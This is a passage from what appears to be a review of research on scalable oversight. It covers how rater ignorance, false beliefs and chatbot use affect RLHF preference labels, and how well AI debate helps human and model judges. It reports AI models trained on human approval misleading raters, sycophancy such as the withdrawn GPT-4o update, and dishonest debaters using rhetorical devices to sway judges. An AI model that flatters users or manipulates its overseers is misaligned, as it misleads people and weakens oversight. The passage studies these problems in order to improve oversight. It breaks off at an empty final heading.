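The measurements of people still stand, though Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Raters made more mistakes when they judged these particular trained models, and they accepted more wrong answers. But these results no longer show that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that is given the material it scores, produces such models.

The critics' corrected experiment covered only one of the three training runs, and it measured accuracy without asking people to judge the new outputs. A model can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong, and only human raters could show whether this one did. The critics accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they argue that the paper they criticize provides little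 evidence about how often it happens when developers train on labels from paid raters.

The programming result, a rise in human error from 31.3% to 45.7%, has the same kind of flaw, though nobody has shown that it is wrong. The training software cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit gave the model an incentive to write dense code, which was one of the things that made its mistakes hard to find. The result also comes from only ten students and was barely statistically significant. Neither team asked people to judge programs from a model that had seen every problem in full and had enough room to write a readable answer.

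## What preference datasets and deployed systems show

AI developers seldom watch their raters make decisions. They receive the finished labels, often tens of thousands, and after a product is released they also collect its users' clicks. Researchers have searched these labels and clicks for signs of ignorance and false belief. This evidence is closer to real training than most experiments are, but it is harder to interpret because the records rarely show what a rater knew or believed.

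### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion on the question. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People make them up on the spot, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF labels may contain many non-attitudes. They say developers have put great effort into combining conflicting labels and very little into checking whether each label records a preference at all. They accept that raters usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden judgements, such as how harmful a request is.

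They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. People form both on the spot, but they base constructed preferences on considerations that bear on the question. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The rater may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. Graham's survey respondents similarly reasoned from misleading cues to wrong answers about facts.

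To detect either kind, a researcher can ask the same rater again, as Graham did. The repeated question can come later, use different wording or reverse the order of the options. Researchers can also compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because that rater is consistent.

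Few datasets allow such checks, because people seldom rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Such pairs made up 56% of the typical PRISM rater's similar pairs and 37% of the typical PluriHarms rater's.

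In 44 cases in the PRISM preference dataset, the same person gave scores far apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They decided largely by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the split depends on their judgement. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the count of 25 doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

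### Unstable answers that cancel out, and some that don't

PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that ask for essentially the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
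| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

More than a fifth of raters changed their scores sharply on the app requests, but the average barely moved because they changed in both directions. About as many did so on the reactor requests, but the average fell by 15 points, and one person went from 100 to 0. The first reactor request mentioned "ignoring alarms", which may sound more frightening than the second one's "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Unstable answers were therefore harmless noise on the app requests but a shared error on the reactor requests, and counting the unstable raters would not have revealed this difference.

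Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for signs that raters held settled views on themes such as self-harm or privacy. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. A rater whose scores vary as much within themes as across random requests shows little sign of a settled view.

The paper reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Its appendix supports somewhat smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent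 half reversed the usual verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Together these 28 requests almost exactly match the reported share, so removing the inconsistent raters alone seems to have flipped about 11%.

More inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, with a strong correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their average score. If scattered scores come from people with no opinion, their ignorance did not average out, and it made requests look safer than the more consistent raters thought they were.

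A rating scale can produce some of this lean by itself. Someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average 50. If three raters give a dangerous request 90 and two pick at random, the expected average is 74. Guessing therefore makes dangerous requests look milder and innocent ones look worse, even when the guessers lean neither way.

The measure may also misclassify careful raters. Suppose one person gives 20 to a worried question about self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions, while another gives 90 to everything on the subject. The careful person's scores vary more, which makes that person look both less consistent and more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the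 problem by screening applicants for those traits.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Raters can mislabel answers by guessing, but they may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. A model trained on such labels could become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice.

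No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The crowdworkers also favored truthful responses. They chose as if they had written the requests themselves, so an agreeable response supported a view they may or may not have held.

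Sharma and colleagues also tested this directly with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, saw a user state a misconception and chose between a persuasive answer that agreed and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Most crowdworkers were probably naive about the harder ones, though about half of the misconceptions came from existing collections of popular errors, so some crowdworkers may have already believed them.

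The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on HH-RLHF, had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

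A larger, more recent analysis suggests that the link between raters and sycophancy is weaker and more dependent on the dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

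| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right. A model trained on this data could still learn to agree with users in general. Chatbot Arena is more concerning because raters there favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims.

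The difference may come from who was judging. Voters in Chatbot Arena compare answers to their own messages, so a user who sincerely makes an invalid claim also decides whether the correction wins. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and its instructions may have encouraged them to judge more impartially. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so this explanation is a guess. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to do.

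### A product trained on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

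The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The update also passed its final tests partly because the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw the problem clearly by Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday. It has since said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

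OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But it illustrates the risk of using the same kind of judgement to train a model and to approve it. If users reward flattery during training, testing whether users like the result will not expose the mistake. A thumbs-up also doesn't distinguish a user who found an answer useful from one who couldn't tell whether it was true or one who enjoyed having a false belief confirmed.

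### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some of the judgement in human labels comes from AI. The first estimates come from studies of online workers paid to write summaries. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for 33–46% of their summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that figure.

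Newer estimates vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They flagged under 10% of respondents on Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, simply asking people not to use AI reduced detected use to zero. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, so these figures are estimates too.

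Researchers don't always remove AI-written answers from the data they collect from crowdworkers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) questioned 100 researchers who had gathered written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by AI, and six of the 44 said they had kept such answers in the data without special treatment.

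All these studies measured writing, and the rates for reward labels could be quite different. Choosing between two drafts takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to use AI, but their AI use is also harder to detect because a click has no writing style. The closest evidence is a news report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), based on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI have lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that this happens "all the time". The staffing company Mercor told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. Anonymous accounts from a few workers are enough to show that the problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

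Other developers encourage raters to use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model project, recommended advanced models to annotators who might not be experts in every kind of mathematics or coding problem. It reported that people guiding models did better than people or models alone. A rater who would otherwise guess may well give a better label with help.

When the chatbot is wrong, its mistake can spread to the labels. Suppose all the raters on the vaccine question are as naive as Ruth, and 30% of them ask the same chatbot, which prefers the false draft. The other 70% guess and split evenly, so the false draft wins 65% of the labels. Unlike Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who saw GPT-4's suggestions as part of the experiment, these raters would leave no record of the influence. Ruth could copy the chatbot's verdict without forming a view on vaccines, so the labels could favor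 a false claim that none of the raters believed. If the chatbot were an earlier version of the model in training, training would reward the new version for repeating the old one's mistakes.

### What a label would have to record

One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The random choices would look like Ruth's labels and the sabotage would look like Daniel's, although the contractor knew which answer was better.

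Preference datasets seldom contain the information needed to distinguish these cases. Most record which answer the rater preferred, but few record how sure the rater was. A numerical score doesn't show this either, because a harm rating of 50 could mean "moderately harmful" or "no idea". To compare confidence with correctness, a company would have to ask raters separately how certain they are of each label, include some questions with known answers, and repeat some questions later. The table shows what each source of a wrong label would probably look like in such records.

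| Source of the wrong label | Stated certainty | Answer when asked again weeks later | What else would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | Near 50% | The same about half the time | An "unsure" option |
| Misleading cue | Sometimes high | Often the same, but less certain | A reworded version of the question |
| False belief | Above 90% | Nearly always the same | The rater's reasons, and where they learned it |
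| Chatbot's verdict | Could be anything | Depends on the chatbot | A record of the tools the rater used |
| Sabotage | Could be anything | Unpredictable | Errors on very easy questions |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. A rater needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. For a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. The researchers also recommend recording completion times and letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

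Chatbot use is harder to record, because the record depends partly on raters' honesty. A rater who expects to be dismissed for consulting a chatbot has a good reason not to mention it.

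## Debate experiments with human judges

Researchers who run debate experiments can record which answer a judge favoured, and how strongly, before hearing any arguments. Preference datasets usually leave this out. The first experiments in which debate clearly worked used judges who started with no opinion. Two later teams tested judges who held false beliefs, and a third tested whether rhetorical devices could sway judges who lacked the facts.

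### Judges who had not read the story

Researchers can ensure that judges start out naive by asking them about a text they cannot read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, most of them students on a university debate team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers.

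In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer model and kept the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. The models are now old, but the results still clearly show that debate can help people who lack information.

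These judges closely fit the definition of naive. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Some judges still formed mistaken intuitions during the debates. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. The researchers did not test judges with strong opinions, which they list as a limitation.

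The judges could also check the arguments against verified quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The later experiments didn't provide verified quotations, so their lower accuracies don't necessarily reflect their judges' beliefs.

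### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with opposing views on COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work, from 650 survey respondents. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. They judged each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of argument by GPT-4o. The AI could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges could not open.

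The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and may have made sceptics more accurate. That difference is uncertain, because a test of whether the effect of the procedure depended on the judge's views was not statistically significant.

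Both groups also started at nearly the same accuracy. The sceptics got 62% of the claims right before the debates, the same score as somebody who knew the answers to 24% of them and tossed a coin for the rest. If the sceptics had been badly misinformed about these claims, they should have started well below the mainstream judges, and probably below 50%.

The choice of claims may explain this. One stated that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones, which a person who distrusts all masks can easily accept. Another was about how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses, and few people in either group are likely to have had an opinion on that. "Sceptical" therefore describes a person's outlook on the pandemic, and is weak evidence that they held a false belief about the claim they were judging. On most of these claims, the typical sceptic was probably closer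 to Ruth than to Daniel.

Judges' confidence in their first answer is a better guide. Rahman and colleagues also sorted the sessions by this confidence, regardless of the judges' views on the pandemic.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
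| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate corrected a third of the errors that judges were confident about, and nearly two thirds of those they were unsure of. A gap in this direction follows from the Bayesian arithmetic, but the researchers did not report a test of it, and the top confidence band is wide enough to include many judges who were only fairly sure. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of confident errors than debate did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Debate's main advantage was that judges at every level of confidence abandoned right answers much less often after a debate than after a consultancy.

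Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The design favours debate in these comparisons because the debates took place after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. The two groups' similar starting accuracy doesn't rule out this advantage, because it measures what they knew about COVID-19 and not how well they weighed arguments.

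### When the consultant agrees with the judge

Whether a consultant agreed with a judge was a matter of luck, but it made a large difference to the result.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Right afterwards: all | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Wrong | Agrees | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
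| Right | Disagrees | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |

Judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, compared with 14% of those in which the consultant agreed. This suggests that judges usually yielded to disagreement, although Rahman and colleagues write that it frequently triggered resistance. Three short rounds of argument should have persuaded fewer judges if they had firmly believed their first answer, which is another sign that most of them, in both groups, held their views loosely.

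Correct consultants had some advantage. They persuaded judges who started out wrong 75% of the time, while incorrect consultants persuaded judges who started out right 51% of the time. Accuracy still fell slightly overall because most judges started out right, so more switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one than the reverse.

Sceptics were more likely than mainstream judges to keep a correct answer when a consultant argued against it, which explains much of their better result with consultancy. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI, but the study can't test that idea. Some of these percentages come from as few as 40 sessions.

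### Judges sorted by what they believed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) links a judge's general belief more closely to the disputed claim. The researchers wrote questions about ten technologies, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" judges and the rest "erroneous".

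The debate then addressed a narrower question that the general belief should influence. In the supersonic example, one side argued correctly that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other side argued that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes these aircraft never worked should find the second account more natural. In one debate, the honest side pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the dishonest side insisted that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Across the human experiments, about 67% of people's answers to the narrower questions matched their general belief.

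Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, with each debater getting three turns of up to 100 words. The analysis included 507 people, who each took part in only one session, so nobody carried over lessons from an earlier one. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent, with the number of judges in brackets.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3 → 57.6 (92) | 51.3 → 48.8 (80) |
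| Grounded | 61.7 → 70.2 (47) | 60.4 → 58.3 (48) |
| Erroneous | 20.0 → 44.4 (45) | 37.5 → 34.4 (32) |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant, but the gains within each group were not after correction for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues treat the difference between the groups as describing only their sample, and they note that erroneous judges had more room to improve. Fewer than half of those judges had the right answer even after the debate.

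Converting the percentages back into numbers of people shows that debate corrected mistakes at about the same rate in both groups. Of the 36 erroneous judges who began with the wrong answer, 13 (36%) switched to the right one, compared with 6 of the 18 grounded judges (33%) who began with the wrong answer. The erroneous judges gained more points because twice as many of them had a mistake to correct. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

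In the debates, about 35% of the judges who started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started out right. This doesn't fit well with the idea that debate merely made people less sure of their first answers, so that judges who began at 20% would drift towards 50% without learning anything. In the consultancies, judges switched at similar rates whether they had started out wrong (41%) or right (44%). Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest increase among the procedures with a single judge, with no gain in accuracy.

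*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar weakness of one-sided advice in conversations between a person and a single language model. When people had little confidence in their answer, the model was equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth.

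The erroneous judges may not have been misinformed in the strict sense. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects because they wanted weak prior beliefs, and they made participants pick one of the two general statements, so someone who had never thought about quantum computers had an even chance of landing in the erroneous group. Before the debate, erroneous judges rated their confidence in the narrower answer at 61 out of 100 on average, only slightly above the grounded judges' 55. The erroneous group probably contained some people like Daniel and many like Ruth who had guessed wrong. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

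Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. If the debate had changed their general belief, it should have helped with the new question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, and from 31.3% to 47.9% among erroneous judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, but accuracy after the debate was not significantly better than chance. Their estimate of how this result compares with the ordinary debate result ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the experiment is inconclusive.

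### Votes and discussion among judges

A developer could also have several judges assess the same debate. Carro and colleagues took people who had already judged the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant under both voting methods.

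Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Judges in the experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time after a debate. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. The resulting 65.3% is the highest final accuracy in the human experiments, but a difference of two groups is weak evidence that weighted votes beat simple ones.

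The result also depended on who was in the group. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members were grounded, but only 44.4% of the time when most were erroneous. Debate had weakened the shared error in these mostly erroneous groups, where the vote had been right 19.4% of the time before, but the majority would still mislead a developer more often than not.

In another experiment, discussing a debate did not make judges more accurate. 127 people watched a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The debate appeared to raise their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, and average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two language models did not improve significantly either.

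Confident judges were still more likely to be right in these experiments. Among the judges of ordinary debates and those who later joined human discussions, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Confidence was a much better guide in one of the debate formats tested by Khan and colleagues, where judgements with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Their judges could rely on genuine quotations, whereas a judge in the newer study could be confident because an invented account sounded plausible.

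### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A debater may be able to mislead naive judges with style alone, even though they have no false belief to overcome. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four detective stories, each with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions to stick to the facts of the case. Judges had not read the story and saw only the debate.

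The researchers wrote a plain version of each debate and then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices: anchoring (changing where the side returned to information it had already introduced), logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, technical jargon, or extra length. The rewritten side was sometimes the honest one and sometimes the dishonest one, so the team could separate the device's effect from the strength of the case. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

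On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 50 of 100 judges would otherwise have believed a debater, about 59 would when that debater used a device.

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
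| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No device had a statistically significant effect on its own, because each estimate rests on a fraction of the participants. The result supports a claim about the four devices together, but it does not prove that anchoring works in debates. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who found them more convincing may have been responding to content as well as length.

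Before recruiting anybody, Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side with the device and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Ordinary jargon or padding might therefore move people less than 8.6 points. However, training a model to win debates would also reinforce whatever worked on its judges, so the selected debates may resemble the ones that matter most for oversight.

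Some participants seem to have noticed the devices and resisted them. Of the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have rejected an argument first and then decided that it was the manipulative one.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Under the model of base-rate neglect described earlier, the last speaker would have the advantage instead. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the mysteries in which it spoke first were easier to solve.

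Together, these two figures put overall accuracy close to 50%, far below the results with hidden texts. These were hard cases because the researchers had chosen, as the innocent suspect, the person readers of the original story most often thought guilty. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, although careful people may do so anyway.

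### Does debate help the uninformed more than the misinformed?

Whether debate helps judges depends on how help is measured. The table lists the comparisons from the two studies that recorded judges' beliefs. It uses the results for individual judges and debates on the question they had first answered.

| Comparison | Judges less likely to be misinformed | Judges more likely to be misinformed |
|---|---|---|
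| Rahman and colleagues: gain in accuracy | Mainstream: 6.9 points | Sceptical: 7.0 points |
| Rahman and colleagues: wrong answers corrected | Low confidence: 61.5% | Strong confidence: 33.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: gain in accuracy | Grounded: 8.5 points | Erroneous: 24.4 points |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong answers corrected | Grounded: 33% | Erroneous: 36% |

Comparing gains in accuracy favours misinformed judges whenever they start out less accurate than naive ones, because more of them have a wrong answer to correct, even if each mistaken judge is no easier to persuade. The gain is still a good measure for a company that wants to know how much debate would improve its labels, but a researcher studying whether false beliefs resist correction should look only at judges who began with a wrong answer.

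Among those judges, the labels "grounded" and "erroneous" made no visible difference, but confidence did. I give the confidence comparison more weight because a misinformed overseer is by definition confident. Carro and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the same direction. Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence so far tentatively suggests that debate corrects judges' mistakes more often when they are uncertain than when they are confident.

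The uninformed judges behind the 84% and 88% results in the early studies also had verified quotations and questions whose answers lay in a single short story. Comparing their results with those of other experiments therefore can't establish that debate works best for the uninformed. To attribute a difference between naive and misinformed judges to their beliefs, an experiment would have to give both groups the same debates with the same evidence.

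The short debates may also have put misinformed judges at a disadvantage, since by Bayes' rule they need more separate pieces of evidence than naive judges do. Both studies of prior beliefs ended the debates after three rounds, and neither tested whether confident judges who were still wrong then would have changed their minds after six.

Finding enough misinformed judges is a practical obstacle. In the survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so about one answer in eleven was a confident error. At that rate, about nine of the 92 people who judged Carro and colleagues' main debates would have been misinformed.

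## Experiments with language models as judges

Confident, mistaken people are hard to recruit, but an experimenter can give a model a false belief with one sentence of instructions, or withhold a document from it and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Because a model retains nothing between runs, it can judge the same debate once with a true belief and once with a false one, which no person can do. Running models is also cheap, so experiments can be large. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed more than 75,000 decisions by models.

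This control has limits because a model may remember from its training the information in a missing document, and a model instructed to believe something may only act as if it does.

### Grading without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how well LLM judges grade a text when they can't see the material it should agree with. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system found three passages on the subject and replied that they did not give the cost, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three attempts, but it caught the mistake when it was also shown the passages.

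A better judge did not make up for missing documents. Kumar and colleagues gave three models 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on sound and faulty claims, where guessing scores 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. In another test, a judge given only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

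Without the documents, the judges scored close to chance, but their guesses were not evenly split. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, flagged most of the news summary sentences it checked without the article.

| Material shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| A correct summary written by a person | 95% | 85% |
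| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% |

The person's summary contained nothing false, yet it removed most of the benefit of the article. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge treats a true sentence as unsupported when the other summary has no counterpart to it. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. Balanced accuracy was 91.9% with the reference alone, 85.2% with the source alone and 64.5% with neither.

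In one test, a judge made more false complaints when given irrelevant passages than when given none. It made an average of 12.4 false complaints about each sound answer with no passages, 7.5 with relevant ones, and 20.9 with passages retrieved for a different question. The irrelevant passages also raised the share of real errors it found from 61% to 76%, but only because it objected to more of the text. Since these passages were irrelevant rather than false, the test doesn't show how a judge would handle a convincing falsehood.

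### A question that calls up a belief

A language model judge still has its knowledge from training when the source is withheld. Kumar and colleagues found this when they had a judge grade answers to short factual questions. They expected it to do worse without the question, but it did better. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question but not the source, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it had both the question and the source.

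The question probably led the judge to recall its own answer and reject answers that differed from it. The recalled answers may well have often been wrong, since two other models got only 32% and 45% right when they answered questions from the same dataset without a source. The prompts with and without the question differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. If this explanation is right, the judge was closer to Daniel than to Ruth once it had read the question, although the researchers had only withheld information.

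### Acting on a naive judge's criticism

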